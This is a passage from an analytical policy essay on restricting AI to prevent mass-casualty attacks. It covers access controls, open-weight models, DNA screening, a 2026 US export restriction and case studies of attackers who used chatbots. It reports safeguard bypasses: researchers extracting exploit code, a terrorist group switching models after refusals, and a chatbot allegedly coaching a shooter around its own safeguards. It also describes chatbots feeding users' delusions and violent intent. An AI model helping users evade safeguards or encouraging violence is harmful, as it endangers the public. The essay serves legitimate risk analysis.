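A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that safeguards relying on what the user types cannot tell them apart, because an attacker can invent a good reason for asking. He proposes sorting a model's answers by risk. Everyone would get ordinary answers, clearly harmful requests would still be blocked, and only people whose institution has vouched for them would get answers on subjects such as advanced virology.

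The title is too strong, since Wybitul proposes a design but does not test it. He also leaves open who would check the credentials and how to draw the categories. He accepts that the scheme would raise problems of privacy and unequal access. An independent researcher, or one at a small institute in a poor country, might have nobody to vouch for them.

AI companies already give some users more access than others. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 available to everyone but limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic also loosens its biology safeguards for verified life scientists through a separate programme.

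The closest counterpart to restricting access to AI models is pesticide licensing, which has a mixed record. A licence controls who buys a pesticide but not who can get hold of it once it is stored at home. An AI company has an advantage over a pesticide seller because it can monitor how customers use the model and cut off their access.

Verification is weakest against a qualified person with bad intentions. This matters a good deal if the best models mainly multiply the abilities people already have, as Anthropic's own trials suggest, because the models then give the most help to people with credentials.

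### Withholding the weights

A company can monitor its users only if it keeps the model's weights (its trained parameters) private. But open weights let outsiders study a model, adapt it to their own needs and avoid depending on a few large companies.

The protection lasts only until someone else releases an equally good model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that open-weight models tended to trail the best closed ones by six to 12 months. Three months later, Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year and said it had shrunk. Estimates from mid-2026 range from three to 12 months, depending on the ability measured.

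Those estimates come mostly from general benchmarks, and the gap in dangerous skills may differ. The gap in factual knowledge about pathogens seems small, judging by the high scores of open-weight models in Reflection AI's tests. There may be hardly any gap for specialised biological models, since developers usually publish the weights.

Open models seem to have caught up on routine tasks but still trail by some months on the most difficult ones. Anthropic says that Fable 5, without its safeguards, could give an attacker abilities "they could not find anywhere else", and that it outperforms experts on some very complex biological tasks. The company also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. However, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same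 software flaws as Fable 5 in one disputed test. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both kinds of claim, because saying that its models are more capable advertises them, and saying that Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 makes a lapse in Fable 5's safeguards look harmless.

### Controlling physical inputs

The materials for a biological weapon may include synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is a genuine laboratory. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to do both.

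Screening DNA orders places little burden on honest customers, because most orders have nothing to do with dangerous organisms, and a researcher who needs a listed sequence can explain why. The main weakness is that the consortium's agreement does not bind suppliers outside it. Some laboratories also own machines that make short pieces of DNA, so complete rules would have to cover those machines.

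AI can make screening harder. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported that screening software missed many toxins and other dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. After an update, the software caught on average about 97 per cent of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3 per cent would have been dangerous.

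Controls on materials work whether someone uses an open-weight model, a closed one or no AI. DNA screening has gaps in coverage, which make it like a licensing rule that some sellers ignore. If every supplier took part, it would be closer to Sri Lanka's nationwide pesticide bans. DNA screening offers no protection against cyberattacks, which need few special materials.

### Switching to another model

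An attacker who cannot use one model can try the next best. The earlier formula for method substitution applies here too, with each model's uplift in place of a method's case fatality:

Share of risk removed = 1 − (1 − share who give up) × (uplift of the next-best model ÷ uplift of the restricted model)

Suppose that the restricted model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by five. The other numbers in the table are fictional too.

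| Next-best option | Risk removed if nobody gives up | Risk removed if 30% give up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools (uplift 1) | 80% | 86% |
| Much weaker model (uplift 3) | 40% | 58% |
| Slightly weaker model (uplift 4.5) | 10% | 37% |
| Equally good model (uplift 5) | 0% | 30% |

The first row is the best case for restriction. In the last row, a perfect safeguard helps only when a would-be attacker gives up after a refusal, and nobody knows how many do.

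As with pesticides and painkillers, the effect of restricting an AI model depends on what alternatives remain available. So once one AI company has good safeguards, bringing its weakest competitor up to the same standard may help more than making the best safeguards stricter. Neither step would affect open-weight models already in circulation.

### What a few months can buy

If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months, restricting a closed model keeps its abilities from most attackers for about six months. The delay can be shorter if the company loosens the restriction. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic first limited a model of this class to a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, then released a public version with new safeguards less than three months later.

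A plan for a massacre, unlike a suicidal crisis, may easily outlast a six-month delay. Suppose 100 attackers are waiting for a model that would give each a 1% chance of success.

| What happens during the delay | Expected successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 |
| A fifth of the attackers lose interest | 0.8 |
| Defenders halve the chance of success | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.4 |

In the first row, the restriction delays the attacks but prevents none. Delay saves lives if some attackers change their minds or if defenders finish something useful before the ability becomes widely available.

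Defenders first have to learn what the new model can do, preferably by using it, which is the main argument for trusted access. A security team with Mythos can look for flaws in widely used software before criminals have an equally good model. Finding a flaw doesn't reduce the danger until the team repairs it and the hospitals, banks and water companies that use the software install the repair.

Six months is a reasonable amount of time for software but very little for biology. Defenders would want order screening at every DNA supplier, more laboratories looking for unusual outbreaks, stocks of protective equipment, and factories ready to make new vaccines. Most of that takes years, so a short delay helps only if the work is already well under way when the model appears.

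As long as the gap between closed and open models lasts, each new closed model gives defenders another head start of about the same length. If defenders need more time than that, they will be late every time.

### Nineteen days without two models

In June 2026 the US government briefly restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of the most capable models in the world, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. After the release, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one.

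After learning of this, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own noncitizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone, though its less powerful models stayed available. Verifying nationality would be a practical problem for any similar rule.

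On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong people.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Other users had lost the models for 19 days. Mythos 5's partners, who were supposed to use the head start to repair software, had lost it for at least two weeks.

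The benefit is much harder to identify. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anyone who wanted that help could have got it elsewhere throughout the 19 days. The restriction may have been more useful as a precaution against abilities that the Amazon test had not reached. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish its order, and most of the detail comes from Anthropic, so outsiders can hardly judge whether it was.

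No one can use the episode to measure the order's effect on attacks, either. Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the order, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. The order applied to everyone at once, so there is no unaffected group. The 19-day period was also far too short. Even if criminals used such a model for an average of one serious attack a month, more than half of all 19-day periods would pass without an attack by chance.

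## Recorded attacks in which the attacker used AI

Police statements, court documents and interviews with former fighters give some idea of how people who want to kill use AI, which trials with volunteers cannot show. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an October 2026 analysis from a research centre in The Hague, counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog that the United Nations supports, keeps a wider list. It has more than 30 public cases of violence with more than 70 deaths, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026).

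Many of the recorded attackers who used AI might have done the same harm without it. If half of all teenagers use chatbots, about half of teenage attackers will have chat logs even if the chatbots make no difference.

The record is also selective. People who give up after a refusal, or whom a chatbot calms down, rarely appear in it, so safeguards look less effective than they are. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer may leave no log for a company to hand over, so some of AI's role goes unrecorded. None of the known cases was a catastrophe, and guns, knives and conventional explosives did most of the harm.

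### Attacks that needed little expertise

On 1 January 2025 a soldier killed himself and blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people had minor injuries, and the explosion did little damage outside the truck. Officials said that he had used ChatGPT to plan the blast (Reuters, *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say*, 2025). OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him publicly available information along with warnings (Mother Jones, 2026). The company has an interest in saying so, but it is probably right. Its reply does not suggest that it had noticed him before the attack. The army said he had shown no worrying behaviour, though a former girlfriend told reporters that he had described symptoms of a brain injury.

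In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. Mother Jones cites a CNN report, based on court documents, that he had used ChatGPT for nearly four months. Finnish authorities said he made hundreds of queries on subjects such as stabbing, hiding evidence and past mass killings. The chatbot also helped him write a manifesto, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). This is good evidence that he used ChatGPT heavily, but not a court finding that it made the attack possible or more harmful. OpenAI had not commented publicly on the case by April 2026, and it is unclear whether the boy's family or teachers had noticed anything.

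A month before the Pirkkala attack, a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. A television station obtained the suspect's chats from the state attorney's office. He had written about suicide and asked when the student union was busiest, and about three minutes before the shooting he asked how to operate a gun. OpenAI says it identified his account after the attack and gave the information to the police. The sheriff said the suspect had a handgun belonging to his stepmother, a deputy in the sheriff's office. Locking up the gun might have done more to prevent the shooting than having the AI refuse to answer him.

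A search engine or a manual could have supplied most of what these three attackers needed to know. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, concedes in the DW article that a determined person will eventually find most information, but he argues that chatbots make it quicker and easier to find, and that a chatbot acting as a coach is more dangerous than a manual. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, doubts that this makes attacks more successful. The three cases fit Dass's view better, since lack of knowledge was hardly the main obstacle in any of them. But the boy in Pirkkala kept returning to the chatbot for months, as he might have to a coach.

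### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five children and a staff member at the secondary school before killing herself. More is public about this case than about the others, but much of it comes from lawsuits and unofficial sources.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company handled the attacker's ChatGPT account (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". After the police named the attacker, the company discovered that she had used a second account.

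Other people had seen warning signs too. She had a history of suicidal thoughts, and a hospital had held her against her will. Police had gone to the home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point they seized guns and later returned them. The authorities say she did not use those guns in the attack. A report from OpenAI would have gone to a police force that already knew her. It might have prompted another visit or a search for guns, but the earlier warnings had not prevented the attack.

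By September, affected families had filed 37 lawsuits against OpenAI, and British Columbia was also suing the company (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*, 2026). A suit filed in April alleges that OpenAI was negligent because it had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and told nobody outside the company (Michigan Public, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). This allegation and OpenAI's letter may both be accurate, since reviewers can see signs of planning and still judge that an attack is not imminent.

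The content of the chats is less certain. In September Mother Jones published what it said were extracts, but *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that it did not disclose its sources. The magazine's parent organisation is also suing OpenAI over copyright. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), the reporting indicates that the chatbot showed the shooter how to get around its own safeguards. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) reports that one reply told her she could "still be twisted" if she was clever about it.

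A later Mother Jones investigation reports that ChatGPT helped her build 3D-printed weapons (Armed with Reason (2026), in *GVPanorama*). This does not show that she used one in the attack, and the authorities said she took two guns from her home, according to a New York Times report on the website of Edelson, a law firm for the plaintiffs. If the published chats are genuine, they contain encouragement as well as technical advice, and a search engine would not have encouraged her.

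### Boko Haram

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed former members of both main factions of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria whose conflict has killed some 43,000 people. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes her study, which is based on 57 interviews with 27 people. The interviewees said the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for help with weapons, explosives and tactics, and to review past attacks.

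Islamic State operatives began training selected commanders in about 2023 and gave them laptops and paid subscriptions. The factions then set up AI teams of five to 20 people, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots, so they sent their questions to the teams.

The chatbots sometimes refused, but the former members described refusals as manageable. When one model refused or a company blocked an account, the teams could try another or ask their foreign trainers for help. It is unclear whether any company noticed the group at the time. The companies say their safeguards have improved a good deal since 2024, when most of this use took place, but Juelich's study did not test newer safeguards. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites a November 2026 report in which US government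 investigators still obtained viable attack plans from four leading chatbots.

It is hard to know how much the group gained from AI. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. Experienced commanders might have learned that from the losses alone. Another fighter's account suggests a clearer advantage over searching the web: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy" (Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026)). An untrained person cannot easily tell which of many web pages to trust, although chatbots make mistakes too. The study did not measure uplift or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Former members may misremember or exaggerate, but a terrorism researcher at Leiden University said the interviews supported his own findings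 (France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026)).

Some of the 27 former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, although the group used AI only for conventional attacks. That should worry anyone who relies on attackers being impatient or isolated, because this group had money, technical support and years to practise. People do leave even a movement like this, as all 27 did, but a team that shares its methods keeps most of its skill when one member leaves.

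### Other plots, including one with a poison

The known case closest to catastrophic misuse is a plot that police in the Indian state of Gujarat broke up in November 2025. A doctor and two accomplices allegedly tried to make the poison ricin in the doctor's flat for an Islamic State affiliate. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites a private intelligence assessment that the doctor had used search engines and at least one chatbot to research materials and suppliers. Investigators concluded that he had not yet isolated any ricin.

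This fits the trial results, in which AI helped novices much more at a computer than in a laboratory, but it is one second-hand account. It also fits the history of ricin plots and incidents. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. The doctor had the training and, if the allegations are true, the intention. A scheme that gives verified professionals more help from AI might have accepted him, so controls on materials and ordinary police work were probably better defences.

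Less is known about AI's part in several other cases:

- Members of an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT for research before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025, according to Tech Against Terrorism's findings, which McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports.
- In August 2026, prosecutors in Massachusetts said that a teenager charged with murdering his mother and brother had asked ChatGPT for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family (CNN's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026)).
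- Later that month, police in Montreal arrested a teenager who they allege may have used AI to plan a school attack.

### What could have stopped them

The table gives a judgement of what each kind of intervention might have achieved. Nobody can test these judgements.

| Attack | Refusal by the chatbot | Other means restriction | Earlier help or warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Little effect, since the facts were public | Some chance, through controls on explosive materials | Some chance, but few people saw signs |
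| Pirkkala | Little effect on a knife attack | Very little, since knives are everywhere | Good chance, with nearly four months to notice |
| Florida State University | Little effect | Good chance, by locking up the gun | Some chance, since he had written about suicide |
| Tumbler Ridge | Uncertain | Good chance, by keeping guns out of the home | Good chance, since several institutions had seen signs |
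| Boko Haram | Some delay, unless every model refused | Some chance, by cutting off weapons and parts | Slow, through defections and less recruitment |
| Gujarat ricin plot | Little effect, since he also used search engines | Good chance, through controls on materials and equipment | Unknown |

For the lone attackers, restricting AI looks less promising than restricting weapons or acting on warning signs, partly because the table contains only attackers who went ahead. The table is also weak evidence about a future model that could supply a skill that search engines and manuals cannot.

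### When conversation feeds the intention

In some cases the chatbot may have affected the attacker's intent as well as his ability. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot on the companion app Replika, which fuelled his delusions, according to The New Republic. But the judge who sentenced him to nine years in 2023 found that he had homicidal thoughts, and acted on them, before he became psychotic. The chatbot probably encouraged an intention he already had.

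Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, died by suicide in October 2025. In a lawsuit against Google, his family alleges that the company's chatbot Gemini convinced him that federal agents were watching him, then sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy a truck and any witnesses. No truck appeared, and he hurt nobody there. The family also alleges that Gemini later encouraged him to kill himself. Google says the conversations were part of a long role-play and that its models are not perfect.

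If the family is right, a safeguard that screens for requests for dangerous information would have missed him, because he didn't ask how to carry out an attack. In the earlier formula for expected harm, refusing to give instructions lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, while designing a chatbot not to flatter users or feed their delusions lowers the number of attempts. The second measure treats causes, even though a company does it by changing a product, and honest users lose very little from it.

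Mother Jones describes two more cases. According to a lawsuit, ChatGPT fed the paranoia of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. A Pittsburgh man pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and threatening 11 women, and according to court documents he had relied on ChatGPT as a "therapist" to justify his thinking. A threat assessment specialist who had seen about half a dozen recent cases told the magazine that technical answers gave insecure people a feeling of power, which strengthened their interest in violence. If he is right, refusing technical help might weaken the intention to attack as well as limit the means.

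None of this proves that chatbots create attackers, since people who are already lonely, angry or psychotic may talk to them more. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists, but she said it can validate grievances and speed up a person's progress towards violence. Her view is plausible, given the experimental evidence that AI can argue people into a false belief about as well as out of one.

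### Warning the police or offering help

When a provider notices a dangerous conversation, it can close the account, direct the user to help, warn the police, or do several of these. A warning combines restricting means with treating causes, because the police can remove guns while a threat assessment team or a doctor works on the reasons for the danger. It also brings together information held by separate institutions. Before the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI had the chats, the police knew about the fire and the guns, and a hospital knew about the suicidal crisis.

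Closing an account without telling anyone is probably the worst of the likely responses to a real threat. It is like turning a suicidal person away from one bridge without asking if they are all right. The company loses track of the person, who can open another account or switch to another chatbot.

OpenAI says it has changed its rules since the June 2025 decision. It says mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a report. O'Leary says the company would now report the Tumbler Ridge account. OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting people who return after a ban, and refer users in distress to local services. It said in August 2025 that it did not report people who were only at risk of harming themselves, to protect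 their privacy. That is reasonable for most suicidal people, who are no danger to anyone else, but suicidal thoughts are also common among mass shooters, so reviewers need to look for signs of both risks.

The main objection is the number of innocent people who would come under suspicion. ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If an automated system wrongly flagged one message in a million, human reviewers would have more than 2,500 false alarms a day. The reviewers would have to tell a real plan from a crime novel, a dark joke or a confession by someone who wants help to stop. The earlier screening calculation applies here, although a specific threat in a chat is much better evidence than a personality test.

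An unnecessary police visit can frighten a family or go badly wrong, and people who expect one may stop telling anyone about violent thoughts, including a chatbot that might have directed them to a doctor. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have often mishandled genuine reports. The Southport case showed that a report helps only if someone competent follows it up.

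Monitoring also has large gaps. OpenAI has more than nine million users on business plans, whose conversations it rarely examines, and attackers who know about the monitoring can switch to an open-weight model. The people most likely to keep using a monitored model are the impulsive, the careless and those who half want someone to stop them, and a phone call from a trained person might help some of them.

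## Expert forecasts and the costs of each strategy

Because nobody has yet used AI to cause a catastrophe, researchers have asked specialists to estimate how likely one is and how much safeguards would lower the risk. Their estimates are only informed guesses, but they are needed to judge whether the danger is large enough to justify a restriction that burdens millions of honest users.

### What the experts predicted

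The largest study of this kind is Williams, Righetti and colleagues' *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The main question was how likely humans are to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table shows the median expert's answers, as summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

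| Assumption | Risk in the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but strict safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

In the median forecasts, safeguards would lower the risk from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent, removing about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. The study's abstract can mislead on this point because it lists 0.3, 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in sequence, although the 1.5 per cent figure comes from a different scenario.

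The safeguards in that scenario would require developers to keep the weights of leading models private and stop users from tricking the models into giving harmful answers. They would also require major economies to make DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. The world is far from meeting these requirements. Anyone can download capable open-weight models, and in June 2026 scientists and former White House officials were still asking for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

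All of these safeguards are restrictions. The institute's summary lists no question about reducing the number of people who want to cause an epidemic, so the 0.4 per cent forecast is not evidence that restricting means is more effective than treating causes.

Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk had already risen fivefold, to 1.5 per cent. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed 77 forecasters about a slightly broader kind of outbreak, the median for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. Forecasters apparently found the test less alarming once a model had passed it. They then learned that AI had given novices no detectable advantage in completing laboratory work, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent among those who answered a second time.

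The forecasts behind these medians vary widely. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. In a 2022 tournament, biorisk experts put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1 per cent and superforecasters put it at 0.01 per cent, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The superforecasters may deserve more weight because they came closer to the result of the laboratory trial. Before it ended, their median guess was that 16 per cent of novices with AI would finish the core tasks, while virologists guessed 40 per cent, and the actual figure was 5 per cent. However, this comparison rests on a single question that only 17 virologists answered.

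Forecasters also worry about more than deliberate attacks. The later survey counted laboratory accidents as human-caused outbreaks, and changing people's intentions would not prevent such accidents. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. They ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, alongside transport accidents.

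### How many people would try

Righetti makes the guesswork easier to inspect by splitting it into six factors, a more detailed version of attempts × success × harm. He estimates how many people have the education and money to attempt a biological attack, what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, and what share of those could get the materials and avoid the police. He then multiplies the result by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths. His results can't be compared directly with the survey's because he covers only individuals and groups of up to five, and counts any epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.

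The share who would try is one of the hardest factors to estimate. Righetti looked for past attackers with a science degree who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. He found about two in 200 million person-years, or 0.01 per million people a year. As a rough comparison, attempts to assassinate American presidents come to about 0.1 per million. Some people he surveyed gave figures as high as 100 per million, which he thought unreasonable. Public records may miss most cases. They show roughly one ricin incident every three years in the United States, but some specialists told him more than ten people a year intend to use it.

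The number may be low because many terrorists want attention more than deaths, and a contagious disease could kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. But someone who acts alone has fewer allies to protect, and followers of a few ideologies would welcome the end of humanity.

In Righetti's AI scenario, a model enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and produces attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. The last two columns of the table are rough calculations from his central values.

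| Group | People | Would try each year, per million | Would try, with AI | Share of risk | Share of risk, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 74% | 21% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 0.03 | 0.06 | 19% | 60% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 | 0.02 | 6% | 18% |

In Righetti's model, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent (90 per cent range 0.02 to 1.4) to 1.0 per cent (0.15 to 13), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave slightly lower medians, 0.1 and 0.6 per cent, but they had read Righetti's draft first, which probably moved their answers closer to his.

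Righetti assumes that AI would double the share of people outside the PhD group who try. By the same rough calculation, nearly half of the added risk depends on that assumption, so much of a restriction's benefit may come from discouraging attempts.

In his model, expected deaths also rise much more if skill and willingness increase together than if only one does. If about a tenth of science graduates could make a virus and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million became willing each year and nothing else changed, they would stay below 33,000. With both changes they would exceed 100,000, so a society that held down either factor would avoid most of those deaths.

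*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, found that research on this subject was at an early stage and often speculative, which is a reason to distrust all such numbers. Laboratory trials have since improved the evidence on skill, but the evidence on willingness has hardly improved.

### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell propose a way to weigh what a restriction prevents against what it costs honest users. In effect, they calculate

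Misuse-Use Tradeoff = harm averted ÷ legitimate value lost

A restriction that scores above 1 prevents more harm than it causes. They obtain the score by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is the percentage of the harm that the restriction removes divided by the percentage of the legitimate value that it removes. (Their verbal definition has this ratio upside down, but their formula is correct.)

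Suppose a hypothetical company screens questions about biology. Each year it receives 10 million honest questions worth $5 each ($50 million in total) and 100 harmful ones with an expected harm of $1 million each ($100 million in total). The Value Ratio is 100 ÷ 50, or 2. The filter stops 90 per cent of the harmful questions, but half of the harm from those happens anyway because attackers find help elsewhere, so total harm falls by 45 per cent. The filter also stops 3 per cent of the honest questions, and those users lose 80 per cent of the value, so legitimate value falls by 2.4 per cent. The Targetedness Ratio is 45 ÷ 2.4, or 18.75, and the tradeoff is 2 × 18.75, or 37.5.

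| Change to the example | Harm averted | Legitimate value lost | Tradeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $45 million | $1.2 million | 37.5 |
| The company blocks every biology question | $50 million | $40 million | 1.25 |
| Attackers can use a nearly equal open-weight model, so 99% of the harm from blocked questions happens anyway | $0.9 million | $1.2 million | 0.75 |
| Each misuse does one hundredth of the expected harm | $0.45 million | $1.2 million | 0.375 |

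The last row is the most troubling, because nobody knows the expected harm to within a factor of 100. Righetti's range for how many biologists would try alone spans that factor. The open-weight row may make the filter look slightly worse than it is, since honest users could also switch models and would then lose less. But a student with a passing question is less likely to switch than someone planning an attack.

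Anderljung and Hazell want the calculation to include indirect effects too. If academics lose access to a model, for example, society becomes worse at finding the model's faults. To illustrate the indirect benefits of restrictions, they cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not filter it, which would make email much less useful to everybody.

The ratio is less useful for judging treatment. Therapy takes no tool away from anyone, so the legitimate value lost is close to zero, and even a programme that achieved almost nothing would get an excellent score. The cost that matters for treatment is the budget, which the formula leaves out.

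### Objections to restriction

One objection to restrictions is that they limit the freedom of people who have done nothing wrong. A biologist has to prove her identity before a model will answer her questions, and a company that looks for misuse has to examine private conversations. Controls on materials can also be intrusive. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center propose a federal licence for sensitive laboratory equipment, with approval before each purchase, registration of owners and tracking of later transfers. A university could probably meet these requirements, but a small company or a community laboratory might not. Anderljung and Hazell argue that restrictions often work best when few people know the details, just as speed cameras catch more drivers when nobody knows where they are. This secrecy makes it hard for a user to challenge a mistaken refusal.

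The usual reply is to restrict very little. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* argues that developers should prioritize the few abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as a pandemic. Most people would never encounter a restriction that narrow. This answer works well for the general public but less well for virologists and vaccine developers, whose ordinary work falls inside the restricted area.

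Restriction can also concentrate power. Howard worried that a few companies would keep the best models for themselves. Governments can gain power too. In June 2026, the United States used an unpublished order to cut off every foreign user of two leading models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Those who expected more such cases cited surveillance, censorship and repression rather than safety rules, so the forecast does not show that restrictions would cause this. But a yearly epidemic risk of 1 per cent adds up to only about 13 per cent by 2040, so a restriction that made dictatorship even slightly more likely could do harm on a scale comparable with what it prevents.

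Open release does not solve this problem, because a dictator can download a model too. A better response is to restrict things that give little control over AI. One specialist in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* thinks the most effective measure may be screening DNA orders, which could be easier to enact and enforce than rules for AI tools. *Propaganda or Science*, a forum post defending open models, compares this to controlling uranium instead of censoring physics textbooks.

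The post also argues that if knowledge is only 0.1 per cent of the difficulty of making a weapon, AI can remove only that 0.1 per cent. This is a mistake, because an attacker must complete every stage, so the probabilities of completing each one multiply. If lack of knowledge stops nine attackers in ten, an AI model that supplies the knowledge makes success ten times as likely, however hard the other stages are. The comparison with uranium is a good argument for controlling materials, but it does not show that models are harmless.

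The third cost is slower research on defences. *Emerging technologies transforming the future of global biosecurity* describes how AI speeds up the development of diagnostic tests and treatments and helps to contain outbreaks. These defences also protect people from natural diseases, which restrictions on attackers cannot prevent. Natural pathogens account for much of the risk in the forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). For 2030 to 2050, superforecasters' answers imply a yearly risk of 0.06 per cent that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1 per cent of humanity, and the same risk for natural pathogens. Experts' answers imply 0.35 per cent for engineered pathogens and 0.21 per cent for natural ones.

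A restriction that halves the risk of engineered pandemics could still do more harm than good if it delays vaccines and so makes every pandemic deadlier. The break-even point is a one-third increase in deaths per pandemic on the superforecasters' figures and about 45 per cent on the experts'. A narrow restriction with exceptions for verified scientists would hardly slow medicine enough to reach that point, though a ban on all biological uses of AI might.

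### Objections to treating causes

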